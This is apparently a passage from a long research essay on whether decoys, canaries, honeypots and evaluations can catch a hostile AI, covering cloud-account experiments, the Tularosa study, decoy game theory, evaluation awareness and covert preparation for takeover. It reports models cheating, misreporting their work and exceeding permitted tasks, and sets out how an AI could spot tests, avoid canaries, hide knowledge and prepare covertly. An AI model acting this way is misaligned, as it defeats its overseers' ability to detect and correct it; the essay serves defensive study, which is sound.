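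Ghifiardi suggests treating an agent's use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence of an attack, and responding in ways that are easy to reverse. His system, for example, blocked an agent for 15 minutes. Tracebit lets customers list their approved agents, labels alerts accordingly, and configures those agents to stay away from canaries. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect attacking agents to blend in with legitimate ones, so they want agents that deal with critical infrastructure to carry a verifiable identity.

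These measures should help against outsiders, but much less against a hostile AI that is one of the company's approved agents. It would have a valid identity, and instructions for avoiding canaries would help it escape detection. Staff might also dismiss an alert labelled as coming from an approved agent, as OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed the scan of 27 June after linking it to a hacking test.

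### How often AI models take the bait

The most widely quoted figures come from Horizon3, a company that sells automated hacking tests. Its white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) describes a study in which the company's researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton showed 21 AI models 174 snapshots of what an intruder might see, such as lists of files and web server logs. They asked the models which lines looked worth attacking and which looked like traps. The models chose to attack the planted traps 78.5% of the time. In an earlier study with the same kind of questions, 47 human security testers did so 37% of the time.

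When a model mentioned in its reasoning that something might be a trap, it still chose to attack it 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 voiced suspicion about 98% of the traps and attacked 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick voiced suspicion about only 10% and attacked 68%.

However, this was a questionnaire. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstrMD, 2026) notes that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. Choosing a trap had no consequences, so a model had little reason to act on its suspicions. The models also picked out 78% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for the humans, so part of the difference may be that the models marked more of everything.

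Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, makes stronger claims than the study supports. In an interview with Big Technology that Horizon3 sponsored, he said that AI will click on decoys 92% of the time. In the study, that figure applies only to the four models that chose the most traps, and they made their choices without clicking on anything. Antani also told The Straits Times that well-placed decoys and a good process for containing attacks can "render AI attackers completely obsolete", though he added that a capable attacker may still recognise the deception.

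Horizon3's questionnaire seems to conflict with Ghifiardi's first experiment, in which the agent ignored every decoy. This is probably because Horizon3 asked for everything worth attacking, while Ghifiardi's agent only needed one thing that worked. Real attackers also need only one when a good way in is easy to find, so Horizon3's percentages probably overstate how many decoys they would touch.

Horizon3 also found that nearby decoys made the humans 22% less likely to go for a real weakness but had no clear effect on the models, which tended to choose both the decoy and the real weakness. So a decoy may reveal an AI attacker without distracting it.

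### Agents in a real cloud account

Tracebit tested agents that could carry out attacks, so its experiments are closer to a real intrusion than a questionnaire is. It has a large stake in the results, having described AI attackers as "an existential threat to a company like Tracebit". In June 2026 it reported on 951 runs in which ten models attacked an AWS account. In 95.9% of the runs where the agent gained full administrator access, it touched a canary before doing anything critical. *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026) gives the median warning as eight minutes.

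In *Context bombs*, Cox (2026) calls eight minutes an uncomfortably short time to notice, understand and contain an attack, so Tracebit looked for a canary that would also stop the attacker.

The result was the *context bomb*, a short piece of text that triggers an AI's own safety rules. The agent opens what looks like a stored password, reads something about a dangerous biological topic, and refuses to continue. For Chinese models running on Chinese services, Tracebit used subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) compares five models in an account without decoys and in the same account with one such canary, over 152 runs in total:

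| What the agent achieved | No decoys | One canary with a context bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| At least one of ten possible attacks | 91% | 15% |

The text must have caused most of the drop, because ordinary canaries don't stop an agent when nobody responds to them. In a later Tracebit test with only ordinary canaries, agents achieved at least one of their objectives in 70 of 71 runs.

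Context bombs would be a weak defence against a hostile superintelligence. They rely on the model's safety training or on filters run by its provider. An AI running on its own computers would have no provider, and it would have good reason to remove any trained response that made it abandon its plans. Tracebit had not tested models with their safety training removed.

No run with the canary completed an attack without setting it off, although the agents had instructions to be stealthy where possible. The agents were looking for passwords, and the canary looked like one. They also had instructions to explore the account fully, which a real attacker with a narrower aim might not do.

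Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes 773 further runs, with seven models and nine kinds of trap designed to waste an attacker's time or mislead it. One trap gave the agent encrypted files to crack. GLM 5.3 still achieved an objective in all ten of its runs, but it took an average of 31 minutes, instead of four, to reach the first one. This delay helps a defender if the agent has already touched a canary.

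Another trap was a fake security report that listed the real targets as canaries. With four of the models, the share of runs that achieved anything fell from 39 in 40 to 2 in 40. Some agents believed the report and gave up early without attacking the real weaknesses.

With all nine traps in place, 13 of 70 runs achieved an objective. OpenAI's Astra accounted for eight of those successes, in ten runs. Its average run took 81 minutes instead of nine, so the traps slowed it far more than they stopped it. Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive. The exact figures are uncertain because each model had only about ten runs per condition, but the pattern is discouraging for anyone who hopes to stop a superintelligence with tricks that work on today's models.

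### Honeypots on the open internet

In all these tests, the researchers started the attackers themselves. Companies put honeypots on the open internet to learn about real attackers.

Decoys lose much of their advantage on the internet, because automated programs contact every address they can find. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* describes a decoy server that offered tools for AI agents between May and July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, and only 24 attacked it. One visit to a decoy is a good reason to investigate on a private network, but it means very little on the internet, so the operator has to study what each visitor does.

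The AI safety group Palisade Research launched an early project of this kind in October 2024. Its honeypots contained hidden instructions addressed to any AI that read them. A simple script can't follow instructions in English, and a person takes longer than an AI to follow them, so an appropriate and very fast reply suggested an AI. Dropzone AI reports that the project logged more than 12.4 million interaction attempts, only a small number of which showed signs of AI. That small share was representative of 2025, when few attackers were using autonomous agents.

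By 2026, AI agents were easier to find. AWS's MadPot network has tens of thousands of decoy sensors and records almost two billion interactions a day. According to Computertrends, the median time before anyone contacted a new sensor fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. Attempts to exploit known flaws in popular AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of the year to 6.2 million in the third, though most of these attempts may not have come from AI.

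One visitor was probably an AI agent. It found a decoy server with tools for obtaining cloud passwords and running commands. It asked for a list of the tools and, 348 milliseconds after receiving their descriptions, used the right one correctly to steal fake credentials. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes with no command errors, and tried five ways of getting data out.

AWS identified the AI agent by ruling out a person and an ordinary script. A person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have mistyped something. A script could have matched the speed but could not have used tools its author had never seen. The timing also fitted an AI agent, with about a quarter of the actions following the previous one within half a second and the longest gaps, of 30 to 68 seconds, coming when the attacker changed its approach. Even so, AWS is only moderately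 confident that the agent was acting autonomously.

The security firm Symantec caught an agent with a honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI model, which attackers look for because they can use it without paying. To run an agent on such a model, an attacker has to send it the agent's instructions, so Symantec received the whole set. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the instructions listed about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval. The honeypot didn't run the tools, so Symantec learned what the agent's makers intended but did not see the agent carry out an attack.

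Honeypots may also help defenders find out which AI is attacking them, which took Hugging Face and OpenAI a week. One honeypot in *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) releases fake credentials only to a visitor that first names the model it is running on and then writes a short explanation for each request. If the name is missing or looks unreliable, a program compares the explanations' style with writing samples from known models. The program picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time.

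Agents told to give a false name still left useful clues in their writing. But defenders can use this method to identify only models they have samples from. Nobody outside OpenAI could have had samples from the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Honeypots on the internet mostly catch attackers who will attack anything they find. They show defenders which methods are common and give some warning of new ones. An AI that had chosen its target carefully would have no reason to contact a random server, so these honeypots would not detect it.

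### Where decoys have to stand

Ghifiardi concludes that traps must be on the attacker's path rather than beside it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar result from AgentTrap, a system that puts decoys beside a real weakness, which it leaves open. AgentTrap reduced the attackers' success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

Defenders often can't follow this advice because they don't know the attacker's path. Ghifiardi could put a fake key in the right place because he knew about the weakness, but a defender who knows about a weakness can fix it. Defenders need decoys most where an attacker has found a flaw they have missed.

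Roh and colleagues tested a way around this. Before each attack, two AI agents studied the code of a web application and planned decoys around the points that seemed likely to attract attackers. Nobody told the agents which flaw the application contained. If a visitor touched a decoy, used a fake key or attacked one of the expected points, a program sent all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

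The defence prevented most break-ins. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 applications without the defence and five with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, broke into 20 of the same 40 without the defence and none with it, though only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new applications that weren't used to design the defence, ARTEX's successes fell from 15 to none. In about half of ARTEX's runs against the defended applications, its attack succeeded on the copy, where it did no harm.

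Some of the program's success came from its ability to recognise hostile requests at the expected points, since the study did not test the decoys alone. The program also treated each attacker as a single visitor, so an attacker that returned under a new identity would start with a clean record, and an AI could create a great many identities. Ghifiardi's system had the same limitation, because it blocked the agent that used the fake key and let the others in its group carry on.

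A decoy also has to come before the critical detection point, so a canary right beside the data would usually raise the alarm too late for staff to act. The canary could still work with an automatic response as fast as Ghifiardi's, if the intruder touched it before the data.

An attacker who knows what it wants and has the right password may never touch a decoy. An AI that works inside a company may be in this position, since its job gives it access to real systems and it doesn't need to search for a way in. To catch it, defenders would have to put decoys in places it would never go for its work but might go if it were planning to seize power. For example, an agent doing an ordinary task has no use for the sensor credentials that OpenAI's agents took on 19 July, so a fake set would make a good canary.

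## Do decoys work on an attacker that expects them?

An AI might leave sensor credentials alone if it suspected they were a canary, a fake that raises an alarm when used. A canary would then raise no alarm, but the AI would also avoid real credentials that it mistook for a canary. Decoys can therefore catch an attacker who uses one and slow or deter an attacker who is afraid to.

Decoys catch an attacker most easily when it doesn't know they exist, but they can deter it only if it expects them. Deterrence can also interfere with detection, because an attacker too cautious to touch anything sets off no alarms and the defender never learns it was there.

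Zeltser reports that in trials run by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, 90% of participants said they wouldn't publicly announce that they use deception. Experiments with professional human attackers suggest that this secrecy is often unnecessary.

### The Tularosa study

*The Tularosa Study* (Divis, Jones and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with more than 130 red teamers, professionals who attack networks to test them. Each worked alone on a copy of the same practice network, which had 50 real machines. For about half of the attackers, the researchers added 50 decoys. These answered scans much as real machines would, but nobody could break into them. Some attackers in each half received a one-sentence warning that there might be deception on the network.

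Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results for 123 of the attackers. One of their measures was the use of EternalBlue, a well-known way of breaking into Windows computers that worked on several of the real machines. The table gives averages per attacker:

| Decoys present? | Warning given? | Alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real machines | Successful exploits reported |
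|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3.87 | 8.4 |
| No | Yes | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| Yes | No | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.87 | 1.9 |

Attackers made the least progress when they faced decoys and had been warned that they might. The warning alone, without any decoys, had no statistically significant effect. Some attackers still blamed their failures on decoys that didn't exist, including one who complained that the network was "filled with deception".

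Knowing about the deception did not help people identify the decoys. Only one attacker correctly identified any, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys, later writing that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

Warned attackers touched their first decoy sooner, after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned attackers went looking for the deception. These attackers were more cautious later, and only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the unwarned. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) treats warned attackers as more sceptical and therefore less likely to engage with decoys, which fits the login attempts but not how soon they first touched a decoy.

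In this study, deterrence did not prevent detection. Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine, whether or not they had received the warning.

That might not be true of an attacker with more to lose. Ferguson-Walter (2022) points out in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* that the network had no live defenders and that noisy attackers faced no consequences. A person who risked prison, or an AI that risked being shut down, would be less likely to hunt for decoys by scanning everything. Such an attacker would probably touch decoys less often than the study suggests, and fear of being caught would probably slow it down more. The decoys also doubled the number of machines to attack, so attackers made less progress partly because they spread the same effort over more targets.

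### What the attacker knows about the decoys

An earlier pilot study tested how much attackers can know before decoys stop working. The same three red teamers attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart.

The first time, the team didn't know about the decoys. The decoys made up 19% of the machines in that part of the network but received 83% of the break-in attempts. When these attempts failed, the team blamed their typing or tools.

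The second time, they knew there were decoys but still couldn't identify them. They avoided the oldest and most vulnerable-looking machines, which they had concentrated on before, and attacked newer ones, but both kinds included decoys.

The third time, the researchers told the team there were decoys when there were none. The team spent a lot of time looking for them, confidently labelled some real machines as decoys, and never worked out that everything was real.

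Before the last attack, the researchers gave the attackers the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. The attackers still found the decoys harder to identify than they had expected, but they now knew what triggered an alert and avoided triggering one. To do so, they had to use slower, older methods and stop sending their own traffic on the network.

The pilot can't establish much by itself, because it had only three people and they learned from each attack. But it suggests that defenders can safely reveal that they have decoys as long as they keep secret what sets off the alarm. Keeping that secret from a superintelligence would be harder, because it would probably know the manual of every commercial decoy system.

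Ferguson-Walter regards the team's slower methods in the last attack as a win for the defenders, because they would give the defenders more time to find the intruder. The extra time helps only if the defenders have another way to detect the intruder, since the decoys were no longer raising alarms.

### The attacker's choice as a game

Game theorists would describe this as a game with hidden information. The defender knows which targets are decoys, and the attacker knows at most how common they are. Suppose that the attacker gains G from touching a real target and loses L from touching a decoy, and that a share d of the targets are decoys. If it can't tell them apart, touching one is worthwhile on average only if

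(1 − d)G > dL,

which means that d has to be less than G/(G + L).

*Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) describes an experiment in which people played a hacker stealing credit card PINs from a network of 40 computers. The penalty for attacking a decoy equaled the reward for attacking a real computer, so a player choosing at random would break even if half the computers were decoys, and would do best to attack nothing if more than half were. If exposure harms an attacker 99 times as much as one real target benefits it, the break-even share of decoys is only 1%.

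An AI trying to seize power might need to touch many targets and gain nothing until the last. Suppose it must touch 20 targets without setting off an alarm, and that being caught would be as bad for it as success would be good. It should try only if its chance of success is above 50%, which requires fewer than 3.4% of the targets to be decoys. If being caught would be nine times as bad as success would be good, the limit falls to about 0.5%, or one decoy in 190 targets.

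These calculations depend heavily on L, which is how much worse off the AI would be if it were caught than if it did nothing. If the AI expects its developer to retrain it next week, L may be close to zero, and most of the network would have to be decoys to deter it.

They also depend on the attacker's beliefs, which may be wrong. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) observes that most things on a network are real, so attackers tend to assume that decoys are too, even when they have evidence to the contrary. Such an attacker will touch decoys that it had reason to avoid. The red team in the third part of the pilot made the opposite mistake.

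Announcing decoys without building any can deter attackers, but only until they learn the truth. Suppose a decoy costs $100 a year to maintain and catching an intruder is worth $10,000. The decoy pays for itself only if there is at least a 1% chance each year that an intruder touches it. If the fear of decoys kept every attacker away, the defender could save money by removing them, but attackers who found out would start touching things again. The situation is stable only when the share of decoys is at the attacker's break-even point and each decoy has a 1% chance per year of being touched. If a decoy cost $10 a year instead, that chance would be 0.1%. Cheap decoys therefore make the threat more believable, because the defender has a reason to keep them even when they almost never catch anyone.

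### An attacker that can recognise most decoys

These calculations assume that the attacker can't tell decoys from real targets. People were bad at this in the experiments, but Pasquini and colleagues cite evidence that AI attackers can be made much better at it.

On a network where a tenth of the targets are decoys, an attacker that can recognise and avoid nine decoys in ten raises its chance of touching 20 targets without an alarm from 12% to about 80%. But this assumes that it never mistakes a real target for a decoy. The next table shows what happens if it does, assuming that it makes each mistake independently:

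| Real targets wrongly avoided | Decoys among the targets it touches | Chance of 20 touches without an alarm | Targets it must consider to find 20 it will touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 80% | 22 |
| 20% | 1.4% | 76% | 27 |
| 50% | 2.2% | 64% | 43 |
| 90% | 10% | 12% | 200 |

The attacker in the last row avoids 90% of real targets as well as 90% of decoys. It is very suspicious but can't tell the two apart, so each touch is as risky as a random one.

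The false suspicions may hinder the attacker more than the table shows. An attacker that wants any 20 computers can skip the doubtful ones, but if it needs one particular database and that database looks like a decoy, it has to take the risk, investigate longer, or give up. Defenders can exploit this by making their most valuable systems look slightly fake.

### AI models that suspect a test

Current AI models often touch decoys even when they voice suspicion, but they may be more careful when developers test their behaviour by giving them an apparent opportunity to cheat, deceive or break a rule. Researchers also call these tests honeypots, although they are meant to catch misbehaviour by the developer's own model rather than an outside attacker.

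Models increasingly expect such tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, whether it was being evaluated. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the same finding and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of suspicion than GPT-6 Astra.

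The 96% may overstate how suspicious Mythos 5.2 was, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. In other cases, models suspect a test without writing it down. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's testing of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions.

How this suspicion affects a model's behaviour is less clear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one honeypot test telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) also reports that models do more covert harm when researchers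 suppress the models' awareness of being tested, and less when they increase it.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got the opposite result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

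This may be because the models often misunderstood the test. They passed 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a trick. Simply telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference.

A model that believes it is in a test can also lose a reason for restraint. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

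### Does suspicion restrain an AI or only disguise it?

A pessimistic interpretation is that an AI's good behaviour in a test is uninformative if it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that an AI capable of deception may appear harmless during evaluation and behave differently once people are using it.

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of being hostile. Suppose also that a hostile AI would misbehave in half of the tests it didn't suspect and in none of those it did, and that a harmless AI always behaves well. If a hostile AI never suspected a test, seeing the AI behave well in one test would reduce the chance that it is hostile from 10% to 5.3%. If a hostile AI suspected 96% of tests, the same result would reduce the chance only to 9.8%.

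Developers already have trouble interpreting good results. Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's tests in July, and newer models have behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or realised that they were being tested. Anthropic's own measurements may not settle the question. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the company linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for earlier models, but that it said little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

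On the optimistic interpretation, an AI that suspects everything has to behave well everywhere. It would treat a real chance to escape as a possible trap, just as the third attack in the pilot made the red team wary of real machines. It would behave well even if its aims were bad, so its good behaviour wouldn't show that it had good aims.

The main disagreement is about whether the AI can tell tests from real situations. If it is suspicious only during tests, its good behaviour in them is little evidence of what it would do elsewhere. If it is equally suspicious in both, it should behave much the same way in both, so tests remain a good guide to its actions, although not to its aims.

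The evidence on today's models is closer to the pessimistic interpretation. According to Infobae, the models that Hsu and Arnesen studied voiced suspicion in 57–84% of test cases but in only 5–24% of real ones. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's honeypot tests, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task. Tests are still somewhat informative, however. OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* that models that did better in its test of respecting warnings also tended to do better in real use.

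Even an AI that is equally suspicious everywhere will hold back only if it cares about being caught and thinks the test would detect what it wants to do. The break-even formula applies here too, with the AI's estimate of the chance that it is being tested in place of the share of decoys. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of a test, it will hold back if it would lose more from exposure than it would gain from success. At 5%, the loss would have to be more than 19 times the gain.

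A superintelligence would probably reduce its uncertainty about whether an opportunity was a decoy by looking for mistakes in the scene. OpenAI finds that stronger models are better at noticing inconsistent data and obstacles that seem designed to test them, so an environment that fooled one generation may not fool the next. An opportunity to seize power would also be especially hard to fake, because it might involve thousands of computers and people behaving consistently for months. An AI that held back only because it suspected a decoy would act once it was sure enough that the opportunity was real.

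Developers could try to keep the AI in doubt by making real work look more like a test, for example by adding oddities that models associate with evaluations. This might be easier than building a test that perfectly imitates the real world. But it could make the AI worse at its job, and the AI might ignore a genuine warning if it guessed wrong about what was being tested.

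## How much could an AI prepare without probing anything?

An AI could avoid setting off decoys and tests by attacking nothing until it is ready. *Covert preparation* means building up the knowledge, access or resources for an attack while appearing harmless. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes it as one of four phases of a possible AI takeover. In the scenario outlined in *Superintelligence 8*, an online summary of part of the book, researchers first build an AI that can help improve itself. The AI then takes over that work and becomes far more capable. During covert preparation, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if necessary, escapes from human control. It acts openly only when it is strong enough to succeed.

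Bostrom calls the switch to open hostility the *treacherous turn*. Until then, a hostile AI has strong reason to cooperate, and it may cooperate better as it gets smarter.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that this period could last decades. An AI has no natural lifespan, so the wait might hardly matter to it. It could spend that time working its way into power grids, banks, hospitals and supply chains, and gradually influencing policy, with "minimal immediate suspicion". People would give it control because its services were useful, and by the time it acted openly, they would depend on it too much to resist.

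An AI that makes no attempts has no failed attempts to hide, but it still has to find out whether its plan would work and get what the plan requires. Some of these steps involve more contact with the world than others.

### Thinking, working and probing

Thinking requires the least contact with the target. An AI can compare plans, study published descriptions of a defence and simulate an attack. Developers might notice this, because it uses computing time and they can read any reasoning the AI writes down. But if the AI was asked to write a report on the weaknesses of the electricity grid, thinking about them at length may not look suspicious.

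A simulation is only as accurate as the facts that go into it. Suppose a plan has ten independent steps and the AI is 90% sure that each will work. The whole plan then has about a 35% chance of working. To be 95% sure of the plan, the AI would have to be about 99.5% sure of every step. Better reasoning can remove some of the doubt, but it can't reveal whether a company keeps a backup on a disconnected computer that nobody has written about.

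Bostrom retells a scenario by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI prepares largely by thinking. It works out how proteins fold, orders DNA by post and gets one gullible person to mix the ingredients for a primitive nanotechnology. The AI has little contact with the outside world before the end, and its orders look like ordinary purchases. However, an untested design has to work the first time. The AI could improve its chances with laboratory experiments, which would not be probes because they test nature rather than anyone's defences. If it already worked in a laboratory, it might be able to pass the experiments off as part of its job.

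Useful work involves a lot of contact and leaves many traces, but they all look innocent. Jia Tan earned control of XZ Utils by doing useful work. If an AI did a bank's accounts well, the bank might similarly give it more money to manage and more systems to run each year. Complete and accurate records of its work would make it look like a good employee.

An AI can also learn through its assigned work what an outsider would have to probe to find out. An AI that maintains an alarm system knows where the sensors are. One that checks a company's network for security flaws can scan it with permission, and one that talks to millions of people can learn what persuades them. Defenders can limit this by dividing the work so that no AI knows all the defences, and by keeping some defences secret from every AI.

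An AI would still have to probe, or take a risk, wherever its success depended on something it couldn't learn through thought or work. For example, it might not know which passwords were decoys, whether a tripwire covered its actions, or how quickly officials would react to an emergency. Plans need probing least when the AI already controls what it needs, built the defences itself, or only has to leave something undone.

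A plan is much harder to carry out untested if it requires the AI to defeat many separate defenders at once. Suppose 50 countries each run their own defences, and the AI is 98% sure it can overcome any one of them. If the countries' secrets are unrelated, it has only a 36% chance of overcoming all 50. If all 50 bought the same system from the AI's developer, it might have a 98% chance.

Current models can't yet do all of this well. The podcaster Robert Wiblin reports that David Rein, a tester placed inside Anthropic, found weaknesses that AI models could exploit, but also found that leading models were very bad at some parts of acting covertly.

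### Would anyone notice a missing defence?

The 2025 exchange between Buterin, Kokotajlo and Davidson was partly about an AI that prepares by leaving things undone. The sensors Buterin proposes would help even if the AI had hidden its preparation perfectly, because they would detect the weapon as it spread. Buterin thinks widespread genetic sequencing would even catch an attack that used several diseases and chemicals, each harmless until combined. He answers the objection that governments are slow to install anything by pointing to *AI 2027*, in which the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030. He therefore expects the second-strongest to be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings by then.

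Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, and that defenders would have a better chance if superintelligence arrived later. But he doubts that a friendly second-strongest AI would exist. He expects the leading company to merge with its rivals or drive them out of business, leaving its own AIs to develop almost everything. Those AIs could spend heavily on defensive projects and neglect only the few that would stop them.

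Davidson's test, in which staff compare the AI's list of defensive ideas with one from human experts, should reveal some omissions. How strongly an omission suggests hostility depends on how often an honest AI would make it. Suppose the staff think there is a 10% chance that their AI is hostile, and the experts suggest an excellent sensor that the AI left out. A hostile AI would certainly have left it out. If an honest AI would have left it out 40% of the time, because experts often disagree about what is promising, the chance of hostility rises to 22%. If an honest AI would have left it out only 5% of the time, the chance rises to 69%.

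The company could estimate that figure by asking the AI for ideas in a field unrelated to its power, such as crop disease. If the AI matches experts in that field but keeps missing the best ideas that human experts have for restraining AI, the company would have reason to suspect it of holding back. This would partly answer Kokotajlo's point that people can't distinguish a sinister gap from an ordinary difference in priorities.

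A superintelligence could get round the test by listing every idea that human experts were likely to think of and withholding only the rest. Training it to stop holding back would not help with ideas its trainers had never had. It could also supply a poor version of the defence, as Demski suggested. The staff would have a better chance against this, because they can check for themselves whether a sensor detects a harmless virus.

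An AI may also have to hide knowledge that it uses itself. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues, pointed out in the same discussion that hostile AIs would have to stop people from discovering how to check an AI's aims. He thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but that having to do it might significantly constrain an AI only somewhat more capable than people, particularly if the AI had worked out how to read the inner workings of AI systems and had to keep the method secret for a long time while using it.

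Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how far a friendly AI could safely lag behind a more advanced one. Kokotajlo feared that six months would be too much, since the more advanced AI might think of a strategy the defenders had missed, or sabotage their work. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other. But at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expected that making an AI trustworthy would itself set a company back more than three months. Davidson replied that large physical projects take years, so six months seemed tolerable. His argument is good if the attacker has to build factories first, but weaker if it can use existing computers and factories.

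The risk of partial failure would not deter an AI that expected to win the resulting war anyway. Kokotajlo accepts that Buterin's defences could prevent a sudden, total victory, and he suspects that a real conflict would be messier than the one in *AI 2027*. But by then the AI would command huge numbers of robots and drones made in America and China. Even if France's power grid resisted hacking, France would still have to defeat that army.

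Buterin's argument applies much better to an AI that has influence but no army, because it could lose everything if exposed. In the 50-country example, it would face a 64% chance that at least one defence held. The deterrent is therefore strongest early on and would weaken over a long period of successful covert preparation.

### Does suspicion lead to action?

Someone who suspects an AI still has to convince the people who can stop it. Kokotajlo expects such attempts to fail in his scenario because the company's leaders decide in late 2027 that their AI is trustworthy, and everything they see afterwards seems to confirm it. Precautions would also slow the company in its race with China, and the AI is better than any human at politics and persuasion.

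Buterin proposes countering the persuasion by giving officials a second AI, loyal to them and only slightly less capable, to analyse what the first one tells them. Kokotajlo replies that nobody in his scenario has such an AI. The Chinese company's model might be capable enough, but it is hostile too, and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway.

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a scenario written in early 2026 with the help of the *AI 2027* team, the United States has several strong AI companies and a more competent government. An employee leaks a memo arguing that the leading AI, Agent-4, is hostile. The president orders Agent-4 and a rival company's AI to test each other. Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its records, and it points out everything suspicious its rival has done. Human scientists can't be sure which AI to believe, but the president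 has Agent-4 shut down because it is more likely than not to be hostile.

In the same story, China has secretly stolen a copy of Agent-4. A Chinese AI allied with Agent-4 encourages experts to doubt the American findings, and China's leaders like the explanation that Agent-4 was shut down for failing to serve American ambitions. The Chinese company still freezes its copy as a precaution, but Agent-4 has time to send more copies elsewhere.

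Although a story is not evidence of how people would behave, this one raises a possibility missing from Kokotajlo's argument, that a leader with enough authority could act on a probability without needing everyone to agree. It also shows why one leader may not be enough, since a shutdown in one country doesn't stop a copy of the AI in another.

In September 2026 OpenAI acted on evidence about its own AI by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes this as a rare case of a major developer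 holding back a model for safety reasons.

OpenAI had also temporarily stopped training, testing and running its most capable systems with tools after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. That month, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development.

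These decisions are evidence that companies sometimes act on warning signs even when money is at stake. But Astra did things wrong in tests, and OpenAI could compare it with an earlier model that did better. An AI preparing covertly would pass such tests, and the warning sign might be its failure to invent a sensor. OpenAI also plans to keep improving the underlying model, so it gave up much less by shelving the release than it would have by abandoning its best AI permanently.

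Even proof that an AI was plotting against its developers might not make them stop using it. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* treats it as a real possibility that developers would knowingly keep using such an AI. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky doubted that people would act even after a disaster, noting that Covid-19 had not ended risky virus research or led to massive investment in fast defences.

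People might find it easier to act if they were less afraid of falling behind. Kokotajlo, in a later scenario he discussed on Lawfare's podcast, imagines America and China becoming extremely open with each other about their AI research to avoid a race. A company that stopped using a suspicious AI would then know whether its foreign rivals were doing the same.

### The costs of waiting

Developers replace their AI models often, even though an AI may have no natural lifespan. Claude Mythos 5, which AISI was testing in July 2026, had a successor before the end of the year. An old model's files can last indefinitely, but they do nothing unless somebody runs them.

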